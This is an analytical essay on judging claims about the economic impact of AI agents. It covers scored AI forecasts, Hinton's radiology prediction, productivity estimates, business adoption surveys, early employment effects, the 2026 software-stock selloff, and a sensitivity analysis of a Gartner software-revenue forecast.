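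This is close to what analysts told Kodak. In 1994 Prudential Securities predicted that shareholders would revolt when they realized how much Kodak was spending on "digital nonsense", which Prudential expected to bring meager and distant returns. Benner treats such comments as pressure that kept incumbents from adapting. Adapting was surely worth a try for Kodak's employees and its home city of Rochester. But Kodak's digital business didn't break even until nine years later, and it never replaced the profits from film. Prudential's advice was probably better for Kodak's 1994 shareholders than the company's plan.

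## Judging claims about the economic effect of AI agents

Claims about AI agents usually concern what the agents can do, how much AI companies earn, or how the wider economy will change. In the past two years, most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and AI companies' revenue. Forecasters who expected no large change in the wider economy by now have been right, but most predictions of larger economic effects are for 2027 or later.

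### Abilities and revenue

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public, as well as his own. In the table, annualized revenue means the current rate of revenue extended over a full year.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Ratio of 0.34 |
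| AI reliably completes tasks that take a person 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months too slow |
| AI solves a famous open math problem in about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | About 28 years too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Ratio of 0.9 or less |
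| The largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion | Ratio of 0.58 |
| No large effect on output or employment by now (most forecasters) | None yet | Right |

The worst errors were in forecasts about mathematics. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, yet he gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued.

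Revenue forecasts were closer, but the final 2026 figure isn't known yet. Superforecasters expected $90 billion, while Todd expected $225 billion, which would require the companies' revenue to more than double between July and December. Measured by ratio error, the superforecasters will be closer if the year-end figure is below about $142 billion, and Todd will be closer if it is above that.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months usually took six to 18. Stricter scoring can make the same people look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 high-profile public predictions and had settled five by August. Only one came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would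 be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents would join the workforce that year. If a forecast for six months comes true after 12, the ledger counts it as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The ledger also selects forecasts for being high-profile, so its 20 percent success rate doesn't show how often AI forecasts in general come true.

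Some of these verdicts depend on how the forecast was worded. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. The forecast was wrong for programmers worldwide, and the ledger lists it as missed. In October 2025 Amodei said it had come true at Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with, but a programmer deciding whether to change careers needed a forecast for the whole industry.

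### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger gives the prediction a 2021 deadline and lists it as a miss. By then software could match radiologists at some narrow tasks, but no product could read the full range of scans.

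The ten years in Hinton's forecast ended this autumn, and hospitals still want more radiologists. American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Steve Lohr of the New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since Hinton's remark. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

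Even a correct forecast about reading images would not have justified the career advice. In a 2013 study of hospitals in Vancouver, radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as performing procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If software did all the interpreting, each scan would take 64 percent as much of a radiologist's time, so each radiologist could handle 56 percent more scans. Hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans also rose by 56 percent, which takes ten years at 4.6 percent a year. Cheaper and faster readings would probably encourage doctors to order more scans.

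### Claims about output and jobs

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in a journal in January 2025. He used a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of the work in the economy. It assumes that using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would reduce the total cost of each of these tasks by about 14.4 percent on average, so productivity would rise by about 0.66 percent over the decade.

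The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in 2024, when Acemoglu's estimate was circulating as a working paper. They used the same formula with inputs from other studies and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median of 0.68 is about ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure. Other critics objected that the formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

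One of Acemoglu's inputs looks low. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. If that measure is comparable with Acemoglu's, AI reached more tasks within about two years than he expected in ten. If AI saved as much per task as he assumed on average, the gain would be 0.8 percent. But workers also use AI for tasks where it saves them little, so the gain could easily be smaller.

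*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how they expected AI to affect their own firms over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast is about half a percentage point a year, closer to Aghion and Bunel's median than to Acemoglu's estimate.

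Claims about jobs range much more widely. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* models a long-run outcome in which productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of the loss in the first five years. Employment would fall by about 2.4 percent a year over those five years, ten times the rate the executives expected. In another possible outcome of the model, AI grows without limit and employment barely changes, so the 23 percent is a forecast only if one knows which outcome the economy is heading for.

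In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, researchers first improve the methods, companies then turn the methods into reliable products, people learn to use the products, and organizations finally change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings around them instead of just replacing a steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor think rapid progress in the methods does little to speed up the later stages, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give no percentage for any year, so readers can compare their forecast with events but can't properly score it.

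In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value (Cyprus Mail, 2025). It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. The cancellation forecast may well come true, but we would learn little from that about the economic effect of agents, because most of the projects were early experiments. A company that cancels four of its ten agent projects would count toward the 40 percent, but the six it puts to work might change its business a great deal.

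### How many businesses use AI

Surveys disagree by a factor of more than three about how many businesses use AI, mainly because they ask different people different things.

| Measure | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, early October 2026 | American businesses that used AI for anything in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's payment data that paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
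| Executive survey, early 2026 | Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI for at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Ramp and McKinsey figures. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp's figure covers only businesses whose spending Ramp can see, and it misses free tools and AI built into other software. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, 2026) nevertheless describes it as covering "more than half of all businesses". The Census survey is the best guide to American business as a whole, though it covers AI of every kind, not just agents.

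In that survey, AI use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. The ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't went from 0.21 to 0.33 in about eleven months. That makes *b* about 0.5 on the substitution curve, slower than the 0.82 for digital cameras. If that rate continued and every business eventually used AI, half would be using it around the end of 2028. Large firms are well ahead, with 40.7 percent of those with at least 250 employees using AI, according to Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

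A year earlier, the same survey seemed to show the reverse. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use by large companies fell from about 14 percent to 12 percent. Some readers took this as a sign that the boom was fading, but the decline didn't last. Changes to the Census Bureau's question make such trends harder to follow. In November 2025, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services, which immediately raised the total. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead because of an executive order.

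Businesses have forecast their own use of AI fairly well over six months. In early 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using AI by the middle of the year, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that about that share were. The next winter, businesses expected use to reach 22 percent within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use was at most 20 percent by early May. It passed 22 percent by October, so the forecast was at worst a few months early.

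Most of this use is shallow. Among businesses that use AI, 57 percent apply it in three or fewer functions, such as sales. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Productivity and employment so far

American nonfarm productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are noisy, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the 1940s. AI could still be contributing, since an extra half point a year would be very hard to separate from ordinary variation.

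Firms report almost no effect of AI on jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) describes Census questions put to a very large sample of businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these businesses, 2.3 percent said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, and 95.7 percent reported no change. Among businesses that used AI, 10 percent said it now did a task that an employee used to do, and 64 percent had changed nothing about the business in order to use it.

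Among American businesses where AI had taken over employees' tasks, the share that said it did "a large number" of them rose from 2.4 percent to 7.1 percent in two years. This growth was rapid but started from a tiny base. About a fifth of businesses used AI, and a tenth of those had handed it employees' tasks. Multiplying these two shares by the 7.1 percent gives roughly one American business in 700.

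The clearest signs of harm are among young workers in jobs that AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to compare workers within the same firms, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other jobs, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The result held without technology companies, which had their own hiring slump after 2022.

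These losses seem to come from weaker hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find new jobs, not because they are losing jobs faster. The pattern is similar in France, where *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but that fewer contracts ended too. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily was no different from that at other firms.

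Much of the weakness in the American job market can't be explained by AI. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 to workers with little exposure to AI. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, warned that 2026's graduates might face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years". But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

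Amodei's forecast runs until 2030. For the number of entry-level white-collar jobs to halve in five years, it would have to fall by about 13 percent a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16 percent decline over almost three years, or about 6 percent a year, and that decline was relative to other jobs and limited to the most exposed occupations. For the forecast to come true, the decline would have to become at least twice as fast and spread to much more office work.

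### The fall in software shares

In early 2026, investors sold software stocks amid fear that AI tools would make the companies obsolete, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*. On January 30, Anthropic had released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to fields such as law and finance. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell by more than 15 percent the following Tuesday. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that software companies in the S&P 500 lost about $1 trillion of market value in less than two weeks. People called the selloff the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent over the internet.

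The fear arose because SaaS companies usually charge for each employee who uses the product. If a customer with 1,000 users gives some of their work to agents and cuts its users to 700, the seller loses 30 percent of its revenue from that customer, even if the agents use the software all day. The seller can recover the money only by raising prices or charging for what the agents do.

From late January to its April low, an index of American software shares fell more than 26 percent. A modest cut in expected profit growth can produce a fall that large, so the fall doesn't show that investors expected ruin. By the formula used earlier for taxi medallions, if investors require a 10 percent return and expect profits to grow by 5 percent a year forever, lowering the expected growth rate to 3.2 percent cuts the price by 26 percent.

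By October the index had reached its highest level of the year, according to a Reuters report cited in *2026软件行业K 型分化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sell software for managing customers and office work, had beaten expectations, and some cybersecurity shares had more than doubled. Henriques (2026) had already called the selloff a misguided panic in August, in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*.

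The index doesn't show the large falls in some companies' share prices. By late November, ServiceNow's shares had fallen almost 43 percent since January, and Salesforce's had just lost 16 percent in a week, according to the German site AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). Yet ServiceNow's revenue had grown 22 percent in the first quarter. Investors are betting on what happens to that growth years from now, so this year's sales can't show whether they are right.

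Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*, thinks the alarm came early and was aimed at the wrong products. He expects agents to replace personal productivity software first, because one person can decide to switch. The systems that hold a company's main records of customers and employees are harder to replace, and he expects their sellers to lose business one task at a time. Selland helped raise the alarm six months earlier, so he has a reason to call it early rather than false. His order of events is still sensible, and investors can check it. When disruptions are rare, even a good analyst's alarms are mostly false, so a fall in share prices is a reason to look closely at an industry but not enough to conclude that it is being disrupted.

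### Testing a claim about software revenue

In July 2026 Gartner (2026) wrote that agents would expose up to $234 billion of spending on business applications between then and 2030, or roughly 20 percent of such SaaS spending by 2030. A reader could easily turn this into the claim that agents will take 20 percent of business software revenue from incumbents by 2030. Testing that stronger claim requires an estimate for each thing it depends on:

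revenue lost in 2030 = market size × share exposed × final share × share of customers free to switch × progress by 2030

The final share is the share of exposed revenue that newcomers eventually win. Progress is how far the change has moved along the substitution curve by 2030, which depends on the speed *b* and the halfway date.

The two numbers in Gartner's claim imply SaaS spending of $1.17 trillion in 2030. In late 2024 Gartner expected spending of about $300 billion in 2025, so the market would have to grow by 31 percent a year to reach that level. If it grew by about 17 percent a year, a little below what Gartner expected for 2025, spending in 2030 would be about $650 billion. Perhaps the $234 billion in Gartner's claim is a total for several years, which could explain the difference.

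The middle value for the share exposed is 35 percent, slightly above an earlier forecast by Gartner (2025) that a third of the ways people use software would move to agents by 2028. The range for the final share comes from past cases. E-books took less than a fifth of book sales, newspapers lost 71 percent of their classified revenue in ten years, and digital cameras took nearly the whole market. The middle speed is the rate at which businesses are now adopting AI. The halfway date and the share of customers free to switch are judgments, and others would choose differently.

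In the table, the last column gives the loss in 2030 when one part changes and the others stay at their middle values.

| Part | Smaller loss | Middle | Larger loss | Revenue lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | $500 billion | $650 billion | $1.17 trillion | $16 billion to $39 billion |
| Share exposed | 20% | 35% | 60% | $12 billion to $37 billion |
| Final share | 20% | 50% | 90% | $9 billion to $39 billion |
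| Speed (*b*) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $13 billion to $28 billion |
| Timing (halfway date) | 2036 | 2032 | 2029 | $4 billion to $50 billion |
| Barriers (customers free to switch) | 40% | 70% | 90% | $12 billion to $28 billion |

With every part at its middle value, incumbents lose $21 billion in 2030, or about 3 percent of the market. The timing matters most by far. Moving the halfway date from 2036 to 2029 multiplies the loss by 13, while no other part changes it by more than a factor of 4.5. (A lower speed increases the loss here because, if the halfway date stays the same, a slower change must have started earlier.)

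Setting every part of the estimate to its smallest or largest value gives a range of $65 million to $327 billion, which is too wide to be useful. Errors in different parts usually partly cancel. If they are independent, one can square the logarithm of each part's effect, add the squares and take the square root, separately for the smaller and larger losses. This gives a range of roughly $2 billion to $80 billion, or from under 1 percent to about 12 percent of a $650 billion market. The errors are probably not fully independent, since very capable agents would bring the halfway date closer and expose more revenue, so the true range is wider. A 20 percent loss by 2030 is possible, but only if several parts are near their high ends at once.

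None of this contradicts Gartner, because exposed revenue isn't necessarily lost. Gartner expects incumbents to keep some of it by selling their own agents, and calls the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Gartner also sells advice to companies worried about that change. Readers could similarly mistake Goldman Sachs's estimate of financial revenue "at risk" for a forecast of losses.

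An earlier forecast by Gartner could come true without any disruption, because incumbents could earn all of the revenue it predicts for agents. In August 2025, Gartner gave a best case in which agents account for 30 percent of business application revenue by 2035, up from 2 percent in 2025. That growth isn't very fast either. The ratio of agent revenue to other revenue would have to grow by 36 percent a year, compared with 127 percent for digital cameras. In the same press release, Gartner predicted that 40 percent of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent. That requires much faster growth, but a software company can add an agent in a product update even if no customer ever uses it. Further down, Gartner changes the prediction to "up to 40%", which would make almost any result correct.

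AI companies' revenue is poor evidence of what software companies have lost. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in annualized revenue while ServiceNow and others kept growing, so a large part of that money must come from new spending. Some comes from consumers, and some may come from budgets that would otherwise pay for staff. Someone who looks only at software budgets could therefore underestimate agents, as Damodaran underestimated Uber, and overestimate the damage to software companies.

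### Do past cases apply to agents?

Agents seem likely to spread faster than earlier technologies. A family had to buy a digital camera, and a robotaxi company has to buy every car, but a business can try an agent the day it comes out. Agents can also work through the business's existing software. They are improving very quickly, with the best FrontierMath score rising from 40 percent to 94 percent in about nine months, so a customer who rejects an agent in January may find it much better by autumn. However, AI companies need enormous data centers, which could limit how fast they can serve new customers.

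Agents may also speed up the research that improves them, which digital cameras never did. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Understanding AI summarizes it, AI reaches human-level intelligence and then rapidly improves itself, causing extreme acceleration in science and economic growth. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario. If events kept up that pace, forecasts based on past industries would greatly underestimate the speed of change. But the estimate mostly covers the years before the scenario's most dramatic changes, so it is weak evidence about whether those changes will happen.

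The case for slower change rests on the parts of a job that agents don't do. If agents can do a share *s* of a process *k* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If agents do 80 percent of the work 50 times faster, and people still check and approve the rest at their usual speed, the whole process becomes 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times faster. The same limit applies to AI research if experiments still have to wait for computers.

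Law and liability keep people in the process. An accountant who files a wrong tax return because of an agent's mistake is still responsible for it, so they have a reason to check the agent's work. Hospitals, banks and governments also have rules about who may approve what. 虎嗅网 points out that businesses pay for software partly because it controls who can see their data, keeps records for auditors and gives them someone to hold responsible. A better model doesn't remove these needs, though a long record of reliable work could persuade firms and regulators to relax some of the checks.

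Past cases are probably a better guide to how slowly organizations change than to how fast agents will improve. Forecasters who extended old trends in AI's abilities have recently done badly, while those who expected the economy to change more slowly have done well. The disagreement over agents' economic effect is therefore mostly about whether better agents will make businesses reorganize sooner. The most useful number to watch may be the share of AI users who tell the Census Bureau they have changed nothing about the business, which was 64 percent, because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories.
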